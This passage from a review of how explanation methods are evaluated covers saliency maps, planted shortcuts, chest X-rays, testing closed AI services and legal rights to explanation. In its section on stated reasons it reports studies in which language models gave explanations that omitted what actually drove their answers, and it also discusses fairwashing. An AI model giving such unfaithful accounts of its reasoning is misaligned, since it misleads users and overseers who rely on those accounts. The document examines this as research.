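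Nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map that only revealed the answer did not help. This rules out tricks such as Jacovi and Goldberg's system, which highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong.

The study included 1,150 people online, with about 240 analysed for each of three tasks. In the first, the model distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half the images shown. The table gives each group's accuracy relative to the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit. Bold values are significantly better than no maps.

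| Maps shown | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For wolves and huskies, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's answers correctly 84% of the time after the last session, a large gain over the 63% for people who had seen none. It's hard to see how people could have learned that much about the model from false maps.

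The best method depended on the task, probably because Grad-CAM's soft blobs are good at showing that a model uses the background, while the veins and edges of a leaf need finer maps. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show which parts of an image the model used but not what it detected there. If a map marks the ears of both species, people still don't know which ear shape means "kit fox". In line with this, maps helped less in tasks where the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike.

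They name SmoothGrad the most useful method, because it was the only one with a significant benefit in two tasks, although Grad-CAM had the higher average. SmoothGrad was also first in the MAPS ranking, which is encouraging for MAPS. The agreement doesn't extend much further, because Input×Gradient was second in MAPS and among the least useful methods here. (MAPS didn't include Grad-CAM.)

Colin and colleagues also calculated each method's deletion score. Some of the methods that scored best were the least useful to people, and the overall relationship was weak and possibly negative. The evidence for a negative relationship is thin, because there were only six methods and maps helped in only two tasks. But there is no sign in the data that an engineer could use deletion to find the maps people learn most from, which fits the mismatch Biessmann and Refiano found with masked faces.

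A map with low usefulness might be unfaithful, or it might be correct but too complicated to read. An experiment with people can't easily separate these two cases.

### Predicting the model without people

Rawal and colleagues replace the participants with a simple algorithm called AXE. To score an explanation of one prediction, AXE takes the n features with the largest attributions and finds the k real cases most similar to the original on those features alone. It then checks how well the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the original case.

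They applied AXE to the diabetes patient for whom SHAP and integrated gradients disagreed. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4, so SHAP beat integrated gradients by a single neighbour. AXE also ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative, so the doctor can't learn from its scores whether body mass index counted for or against diabetes.

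AXE is more convincing as a defence against fairwashing. Rawal and colleagues used models that decide by race or sex but cause LIME or SHAP to name a harmless feature instead. In ten comparisons, AXE always scored explanations that named the protected feature above those that named the harmless one. Two metrics that alter the input got half of their comparisons wrong, probably for the same reason that LIME and SHAP named the wrong feature.

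AXE uses only real inputs, which resemble the model's training data, but it can't separate features that always occur together. If dogs and lawns always appear together, the lawn perfectly predicts the output of a classifier that relies on the dog, so an explanation that names the lawn gets the top score. Altered inputs can separate the two features, but they may be unlike anything in the training data.

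Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use the whole explanation instead of a short list of features. For SHAP, they plot each feature's attributions against its values and average them into a curve. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read each feature's contribution off its curve and add the contributions to a constant. If the constant is 0.50 and the curves give 0.30 for glucose and −0.05 for age, the prediction is 0.75. They score a method by how much of the variation in the model's outputs these predictions explain.

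Across 13 real data sets, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Accumulated local effects and partial dependence, which directly plot how a model's output changes with one feature, scored 0.71 and 0.70. Much of LIME's deficit was due to scale. When the researchers rescaled the curves to fit, LIME reached 0.76 and SHAP 0.82. The order also depends on the data. If the features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves is provably the best summary of this kind, and SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on all five artificial data sets with independent features.

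Selbæk and Hammer warn that their score doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the explanation. A method that spread its information over forty features could score well but be useless in practice. A method also can't raise its score by describing how features interact, because the score only adds up separate curves.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose another test on real inputs, called consistency, which checks whether cases with the same explanation get the same output. If "contains a zebra" explains why the model labels one photograph "savannah", other photographs with that explanation should get the same label. The result depends on which inputs the model receives. If an explanation of an animal recogniser leaves out marsupials, it may work in North America but fail in Australia, so faithfulness needs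 measuring again wherever people use the system.

SHAP has perfect consistency only because its attributions always add up to the output minus a constant. Invented attributions with the same total would be just as consistent. Selbæk and Hammer describe the same problem in a tempting way of turning SHAP values into predictions, where the individual attributions cancel out and only their total matters.

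### Testing the tests

An automatic score is useful only if it distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Selbæk and Hammer tested this by deliberately damaging explanations. They added three levels of noise to the curves, or shuffled each curve's values so that the effects had the right sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one; guessing would give 50%.

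| Metric | What it rewards | All damage | Shuffled only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Attributions that match the effect of removing groups of features | 98% | 100% |
| Induced predictor | Accurate predictions of the model's output | 97% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that barely change when the input barely changes | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Attributions that match the effect of small random changes | 74% | 35% |
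| Sparseness | Attributions concentrated on a few features | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | Attributions concentrated on a few features | 32% | 28% |

The damaged explanation usually scored better on the last two metrics, because noise tends to inflate a few features and make the explanation look more focused. The ratings for *ShapBPT* suggested that people also like focused maps, so human raters could favor damaged explanations too. But the study covers only tabular data, and nobody rated the damaged explanations.

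Agreement between a metric and human ratings is a weak argument for the metric. Tan relies partly on this argument in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*. Tan hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how much the model's confidence and the explanation map change. The metric is high if hiding the same parts of the image changes both.

In Tan's user study, 21 people rated maps for a vision transformer on a scale from 0 to 10. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM were rated relatively high and did best on the metric, while saliency, guided backpropagation and DeepLift did worse on both. With five methods, the top two would match by chance one time in ten. The metric's ranking was also unstable. On a set of small photographs with a different network, Grad-CAM scored 0.05, hardly better than random maps, and DeepLift did best with 0.35.

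A more basic problem is that the metric can fail a perfectly faithful explanation. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every input and describes the model exactly. Hiding part of the image doesn't change the gradient map, so the metric would show no relation between the map and the model's confidence. Tan also acknowledges that the masked images may lie outside the training data.

### Shortcuts planted in text

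With the coloured squares in their experiment, Bang and colleagues could tell what a network used. Bastings and colleagues did something similar with text. They added artificial examples to sets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and in these examples meaningless marker words determined the label. In the simplest version, one marker meant "negative" and another "positive". In others, a marker counted only if a certain word was also present, or the order of two markers decided the label.

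The researchers checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut by testing them on texts whose labels depended only on the markers. Classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original texts were 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the shortcut.

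A faithful method should rank the markers above all other words. If a shortcut has two markers and a method ranks them first and seventh, its precision is 0.5 because only one of its top two words is a marker. A developer would have to read seven words to find the whole shortcut.

Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simple worked very well for BERT. The results depended on small details, such as how a method combines the many gradients for a word into one number, or which baseline integrated gradients starts from. So an engineer who reads that integrated gradients did well in one comparison still doesn't know whether their own version would.

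A person highlighting the words that make a review negative would choose words such as "dull" and never a meaningless marker, so the maps that missed the shortcut would have ranked highest for human agreement.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Networks can learn shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs), in about 93,000 chest X-rays. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images that showed only the lungs. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

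Networks given only images with a black rectangle over the lungs and everything between them still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Predictions from the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the type of view reached only 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so these facts alone can't explain the result.

This shows that the rest of the image contains useful information, but a network trained on full images might not use it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested the networks trained on full images with masked ones. For every condition, these networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. They had not been trained on masked images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but together the two experiments are strong evidence that the networks rely on more than the lungs.

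A radiology resident who looked at some of the same kinds of images found two of the 35 cases in which a condition was present but the lungs were hidden. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. One person is a small sample, and the resident also had difficulty with full images, partly because there was no information about how the X-ray had been taken. Still, the networks were evidently using something that this doctor didn't see or didn't consider relevant.

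For an enlarged heart, SHAP maps marked the heart but also a pacemaker, which often accompanies heart disease but doesn't cause the enlargement. When the lungs were hidden, the maps marked areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. A radiologist would probably prefer a map that marked only the heart or lungs, but for these networks that map would be incomplete at best.

The same study found a subtler problem in photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly from how much of the disc a central hollow takes up. As one would hope, networks that saw only the disc did better, with an AUC of 0.78, than networks trained and tested without it, which had an AUC of 0.58 or less. But when Sourget and colleagues changed how much of the image around the disc was visible, depending on the diagnosis, the disc-only network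 separated the two groups perfectly. It may have been using the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own. A doctor would agree with a map that marked the disc, but could not tell from it that the network had made this mistake.

### When agreement is informative

Human agreement is useful evidence when something other than a map shows that the model relies on what people rely on. The eye photographs come close to this case. The rest of the image is little help, so a network that detects glaucoma well must be using the optic disc, and a map that leaves out the disc must be wrong. Low agreement would therefore count against the explanation method.

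High agreement would show that the map marks the right place for this network, but not that the method would expose a faulty network. The classifiers with planted markers test that better.

Human agreement with a heatmap is misleading when the model relies on a shortcut, and the risk is greater if a developer has chosen or optimised the heatmaps for high ratings. A hospital evaluating heatmaps for chest X-rays should therefore run the network on images with the lungs hidden before asking radiologists which heatmap they prefer. If the network's diagnoses hardly change, a heatmap that marks only the lungs is probably wrong, however many radiologists approve of it.

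## Closed systems in use: what an outsider can test

The developer of an X-ray network can easily test it on images with the lungs hidden. A hospital that buys the network can run this test only if the product accepts altered images and returns an answer detailed enough to show a change. Some commercial systems give a score for every possible answer, some give only a label, and chatbots reply in free text. Outsiders also can't see what a service does to an image before the model receives it, or whether the provider has recently changed the model.

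### Scores, labels and free text

The less a system returns, the cruder the available tests become:

| Test | With scores | With labels only | With free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Works | Finds only patches that change the label | Same as for labels |
| LIME and RISE | Work | Work, but need more masks | Same as for labels |
| EMI comparison | Works | Coarse, because each image is simply right or wrong | Can use a ranking of the categories |
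| Deletion test | Works | Shows only when the label changes | Same as for labels |
| Ratings of finished explanations | Need no queries | Need no queries | Need no queries |
| Checking stated reasons on changed inputs | No reasons to check | No reasons to check | Works |

In the earlier photograph of a dog and a ball, covering the wall, the body or the ball left the score for "dog" at 0.70 or higher. A system that returned only its top label would have answered "dog" all three times, so occlusion would have given all three patches a value of zero. RISE works better in this case because it combines thousands of random masks. When it uses only labels, RISE becomes the Bubbles calculation, with the system's answers in place of a person's.

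MAPS gives each image a graded score based on the probabilities of all ten categories. An outsider can approximate this with a chatbot by asking it to order the categories from most to least likely, then calculating the fraction of the nine wrong categories that come after the correct one. If "elephant" comes second for a photograph of an elephant, the score is 8/9, or 0.89. The written order might not match the model's internal probabilities, but an experimenter could compare the two on an open model.

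Some chatbots do return scores of a kind, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and some programming interfaces report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested these logarithms through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. Of the endpoints they could reach (each a particular model served by a particular provider), 23% returned log probabilities for between 5 and 20 tokens. If a model accepts images and the prompt labels the ten categories A to J, a list of 20 may contain everything needed to calculate the MAPS score.

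Asking a chatbot how confident it is doesn't produce an equivalent score. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) showed printed codes to seven vision-language models and asked them to read each code, say whether it was readable, and state a confidence from 0 to 100. When the codes were far too small to read, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol counted as confident 98% of the time, but they were confident that they couldn't read the code. An experimenter who took the number as a score for the answer would have misread it.

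### What the queries cost

An EMI comparison on the scale of MAPS takes 28,800 queries to the target, one for each combination of 12 methods, 12 pixel budgets and 200 photographs. For LIME, Re Depaolini and Hasson generated 1,200 altered versions of each picture, which would mean 240,000 queries for 200 photographs. Their pixel masking needs three queries per pixel, or about 150,000 for a single picture.

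| Procedure | Queries for 200 photographs |
|---|---|
| EMIs, 12 methods, one budget fixed in advance | 2,400 |
| EMIs, 12 methods, 12 budgets | 28,800 |
| LIME, 1,200 altered versions per picture | 240,000 |
| EMIs, 12 methods, 12 budgets, nine two-way choices per image | 259,200 |
| RISE, 4,000 masks per picture | 800,000 |
| Pixel masking at three sizes | About 30 million |

EMIs need fewer queries than LIME only if each query returns a graded score. If the experimenter has to ask "dog or bird?", "dog or bear?" and so on, as in the human experiments, the EMI comparison takes more queries than LIME. LIME's queries produce one method's maps of the closed model, while the EMI queries produce a ranking of 12 methods.

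The cost is minor if the images are small. Claude uses one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image takes 64 tokens. At $3 per million tokens, the input price that Chauvin and colleagues use for GPT-4.1, the images would cost about $6 for the full EMI comparison and about $46 for LIME. With images at Claude's maximum of 4,784 tokens, they would cost about $410 and $3,400. The instructions and answers cost extra, and repeating each query ten times to average out random variation multiplies the total by ten.

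### What the service does to the image

An EMI comparison assumes that the closed model receives the same masked image as the reference model. Vohra and Xu describe a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, in which a car is 20 pixels wide. Claude shrinks the photograph before the model receives it, leaving the car about 6 pixels wide.

To measure how much detail survives, they gave the models what they call an eye exam. Each test image showed a random five-character code on a grey background, using one of ten text sizes and one of four background sizes. To read letters half the time, Sonnet 5.5 needed them to be 4.2 pixels tall on the smallest background and 12.0 pixels tall on the largest. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the setting that matches its default, the height needed rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels.

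Shrinking an image could also change the ranking of explanation methods. Suppose a service reduces an image to a third of its width by averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels. An isolated white pixel (1.0) on a grey background (0.5) becomes (1.0 + 8 × 0.5)/9 = 0.56, barely different from the grey, while a solid white patch stays white. Methods that mark scattered pixels, such as saliency, would therefore lose more of their marks than methods that mark compact regions, such as occlusion, and this difference would be unrelated to what the model relies on.

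The simplest precaution is to send images small enough not to be shrunk. Anthropic publishes Claude's limits, and users can check them against the token counts it reports. Google publishes how many tokens Gemini uses but not how many pixels each token covers, so Vohra and Xu had to estimate this from the eye exam.

The model may then resize the image again. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested three open models that reduce every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. Blur and noise added to the full-size picture barely affected whether the models answered according to what the picture showed, and the estimated weight for clarity was between −0.01 and 0.07. When the researchers added the same blur and noise after the resizing, the weight rose to between 0.31 and 0.33. With a closed model, the experimenter could have run only the first test and would have concluded that clarity made almost no difference.

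Services also reject some images. OpenAI's default setting for the two models that Vohra and Xu tested rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels needs 32,400. They counted rejections as wrong answers, and cutting the photographs into tiles raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50.7% to 83.7% because the tiles were not rejected. In an EMI comparison, every masked version of such a photograph would be rejected under every method. If rejections counted as errors, the photograph would seem very hard only because of its size, so an experimenter should record the two separately.

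Models that are allowed to say they can't tell create a similar problem. When shrinking erased a detail, Claude and Gemini each gave a "can't tell" answer about half the time. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of all the cases with a lost detail, and Claude did so in 5% to 9%. A cautious model would therefore score lower on heavily masked images than a model that guesses, even if both could detect the same details. The people in the MAPS experiment always had to choose one of two objects, so a fair comparison would require the chatbot to do the same.

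None of the models refused the eye exam. They might refuse medical images or photographs of identifiable people, and those refusals should also count as missing data, not as failures of recognition.

### Answers that vary and models that change

A commercial model can give different answers to the same image. Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their eye-exam images twice and got the same reading in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and setting. Part of this variation is deliberate, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the probabilities themselves also vary slightly, depending on which other users' requests the provider processes at the same time and which hardware handles the request.

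Random variation lowers the noise ceiling, but repeated queries can measure it. A change of model in the middle of an experiment is worse, because it can affect some methods and not others. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect such changes:

1. Send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" several times, request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities.
2. Average the log probability of each token over the requests.
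3. Do the same later, and average the absolute differences between the two sets of averages. If two tokens go from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.46 and −1.30, the result is (0.04 + 0.10)/2 = 0.07.
4. Shuffle the requests between the two dates many times and see how often the difference is at least as large. If it rarely is, something has probably changed.

On small open models, this method could detect changes as slight as a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents at the assumed prices for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

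They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The test can't distinguish changes to the model, its instructions, the software or the hardware, although any of these could affect an experiment. Fireworks endpoints changed about 2.2 times a year, and Chutes endpoints about 0.8 times. At those rates, the chance of a change during a two-week study is about 8% for Fireworks and 3% for Chutes, but a company that relies on the same ranking for years will encounter one.

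Changes can also reach users through the instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with modified instructions. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Interfaces that return no log probabilities need a different test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where small changes to a model noticeably alter its output, then compares the outputs over time. The paper applies this method to 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

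Routing is harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider could switch to a lighter model at busy times or choose a model according to the query, but they don't measure how often this happens. Routing would be a particular problem for EMIs, because if a service sent clear photographs to a small model and puzzling ones to a large one, the experimenter would be comparing one model's behaviour on intact photographs with another's on masked ones.

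An experimenter can send the images for all 12 methods in random order over the same few days, so that any change to the system affects every method about equally. Resending some intact photographs each day would also help reveal a change.

### What researchers have tried on commercial models

Muzellec and colleagues tested MAPS on open networks, people and monkeys, but not on a commercial model. Researchers have used commercial interfaces to ask vision-language models where people look and which part of a picture they need.

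In April 2026, Song, Lee and Seo compared nine models with human gaze (*UIGaze*, 2026). They used 1,980 screenshots of websites, desktop programs, phone apps and posters, with existing eye-movement data from 62 people. They asked each model to predict 30 to 50 points where people would look, blurred the points into a map, and correlated it with the human map. Each model did this three times per screenshot, for a total of 53,460 predictions.

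| Model | Correlation with 1 second of gaze | Correlation with 7 seconds of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Song and colleagues measured human agreement without access to the models' internals, but they asked the models to predict other people's behaviour, so the maps do not explain the models' own decisions. A model could correctly predict that people look at headlines and faces, and still find the price of a product by reading the small print in a corner.

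ByteDance built UI-TARS to operate interfaces by clicking and typing, so it has to find the right buttons, yet its predictions had almost no relation to human gaze. A model could also score low because it wrote its coordinates in the wrong order, even if it had correctly identified where people look. Song and colleagues report no simple baseline, such as a map that marks the same areas on every screenshot, so it is hard to judge how good a correlation of 0.41 is.

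To learn what a model relies on, the researchers would have to give it a task, such as finding the price, and hide parts of the screenshot to see when its answer changes. Vohra and Xu came closer to this, although they wanted to improve the model's accuracy, not explain its answers. In their "two-step zoom", the model first names the region it needs to answer a question about a large photograph. It then answers using an enlarged view of that region and an overview of the photograph.

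The two-step zoom is a little like an EMI for which the model draws its own mask. On 601 questions about small details, cutting the photographs into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini by 11 to 14.5 percentage points. The two-step zoom did at least as well as tiling on Gemini and came within 2.5 points of it on Claude, with about 40% of the image tokens. The regions that the models named must usually have contained the information they needed.

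The models could still see the rest of the photograph in the overview, and nobody hid the named region to check whether the answer changed. Showing a model only the region it named, and separately hiding that region, would test its own account of what it needs. An outsider could run both tests through an ordinary commercial interface.

### Do stated reasons predict a language model's answers?

Language models can also state their reasons in words, and an outsider can test those reasons by changing the input. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to new questions, but their step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a milder version of this in newer models. When a hint added to a question changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet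 mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that fewer tricks of this kind will work on stronger models, so the tests will eventually have nothing to measure. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

Chen and colleagues proposed this kind of test in 2023, but some of their questions also tested knowledge that the explanation didn't provide. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

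Mayne and colleagues avoid this by taking both questions from the same set of real data. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. An observer, which is another language model, then predicts its decision about a second patient who differs in at most two features. The observer makes one prediction with the explanation and one without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

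gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible argument for an answer might help an observer predict the model's next answer, so Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

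But the explanations were far from reliable. For the models the researchers examined in detail, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who accepted the stated principle would have missed that the pedestrians' sex made the difference.

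Unlike that example, the broader pattern doesn't suggest concealed bias. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the second person had a different level of education, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features.

All these observers were language models, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance.

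Explanations helped language models in the same study far more, adding about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. The language model judge and the people made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps GPT-5 mini predict another model may therefore be of little use to a customer.

Some explanations made people's predictions worse. Hong and Roth describe participants who first guessed correctly, then switched to a wrong answer because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question. In one explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of how it would answer a question about police officers.

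Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible an explanation seemed and how accurate the predictions based on it were. They concluded that training language models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more informative. PASTA's heatmaps have a similar problem, and it matters for commercial chatbots because companies routinely train them on human approval.

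A provider's explanation may not match the real decision process. The model's description of itself may be inaccurate, or the company may prefer to give a different account, as in the fairwashing that Rawal and colleagues warn about.

### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, which is not binding.

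A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

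The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A bank could say, for example, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €300 more a month. Anyone who can query the system can check this by changing the income and running the assessment again.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. A person has this right if the decision significantly affects them and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

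Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so when people can rely on the article in practice may depend on the revised timetable.

US law is more specific about credit. A lender that rejects an applicant has to give the principal reasons, and may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as high balances on existing accounts.

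Human agreement could help a company satisfy part of these laws. Both EU rules require explanations that people can understand, and a company could test this by asking people how easy an explanation is to understand, as PASTA's third question does. But the laws also require the explanation to reflect how the decision was actually made. If a lender rejected an applicant because of their postcode and blamed their income, the explanation would break the rules even if every customer found it convincing.

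Medical regulators are less prescriptive. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's logic when it is available, but set no minimum for how closely a heatmap must match what doctors would mark.

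FDA researchers have proposed a more detailed evaluation, though it is not official guidance. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a scorecard that rates human agreement, which it calls plausibility, separately from faithfulness, which it calls fidelity. The scorecard also rates consistency, meaning that the explanation stays similar after small changes to the image, and usefulness to doctors.

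They tried out every criterion except usefulness on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion in a known position. They compared EigenCAM with Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network one at a time to measure each part's contribution. Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions much better. Both methods need the network's internals, so only the manufacturer could make this comparison. A hospital whose device displays heatmaps could measure their consistency and plausibility, but it could test fidelity only if the device also accepts altered images and returns scores.

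Under this scorecard, a high plausibility score can't make up for a missing fidelity score. A manufacturer that reported only how well its heatmaps matched radiologists' markings would have completed only one of the scorecard's four entries.

### Whether auditors need to see inside

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model can't replace inspecting it. Auditors who have the weights and gradients can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also study parts of the system separately, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its normal behaviour doesn't reveal. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents about the training data and development process, and suggest secure interfaces or inspections on the company's premises to protect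 trade secrets.

The difficulties with resizing and routing support their case. An outsider can spend weeks working out what a service does to an image, which the provider could explain in an email.

In 2017, Edwards and Veale were more optimistic about testing from outside. They suggested that auditors could examine a system's inputs and outputs without opening it, and pointed out that publishing source code may explain little while exposing private data or helping people game the system. The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest that auditors can answer some questions better by querying a model than by reading an attribution map. For example, to find out whether a lender's model penalises a postcode, an auditor can change the postcode and leave everything else the same.

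Access to the internals would help an auditor rank explanation methods. The auditor could compute the closed model's own maps instead of assuming that a calibration on open networks carries over. They could also randomise the weights and discard any method whose maps stayed the same. They would still need to change inputs to find out whether the remaining maps were right.

An inspection also covers only the version that the auditor sees. Chauvin and colleagues note that regulators tend to assess a model once and assume that the provider keeps serving the same one. Even an auditor who has inspected the weights would therefore have to query the service regularly from outside to check whether customers are using the model that passed.
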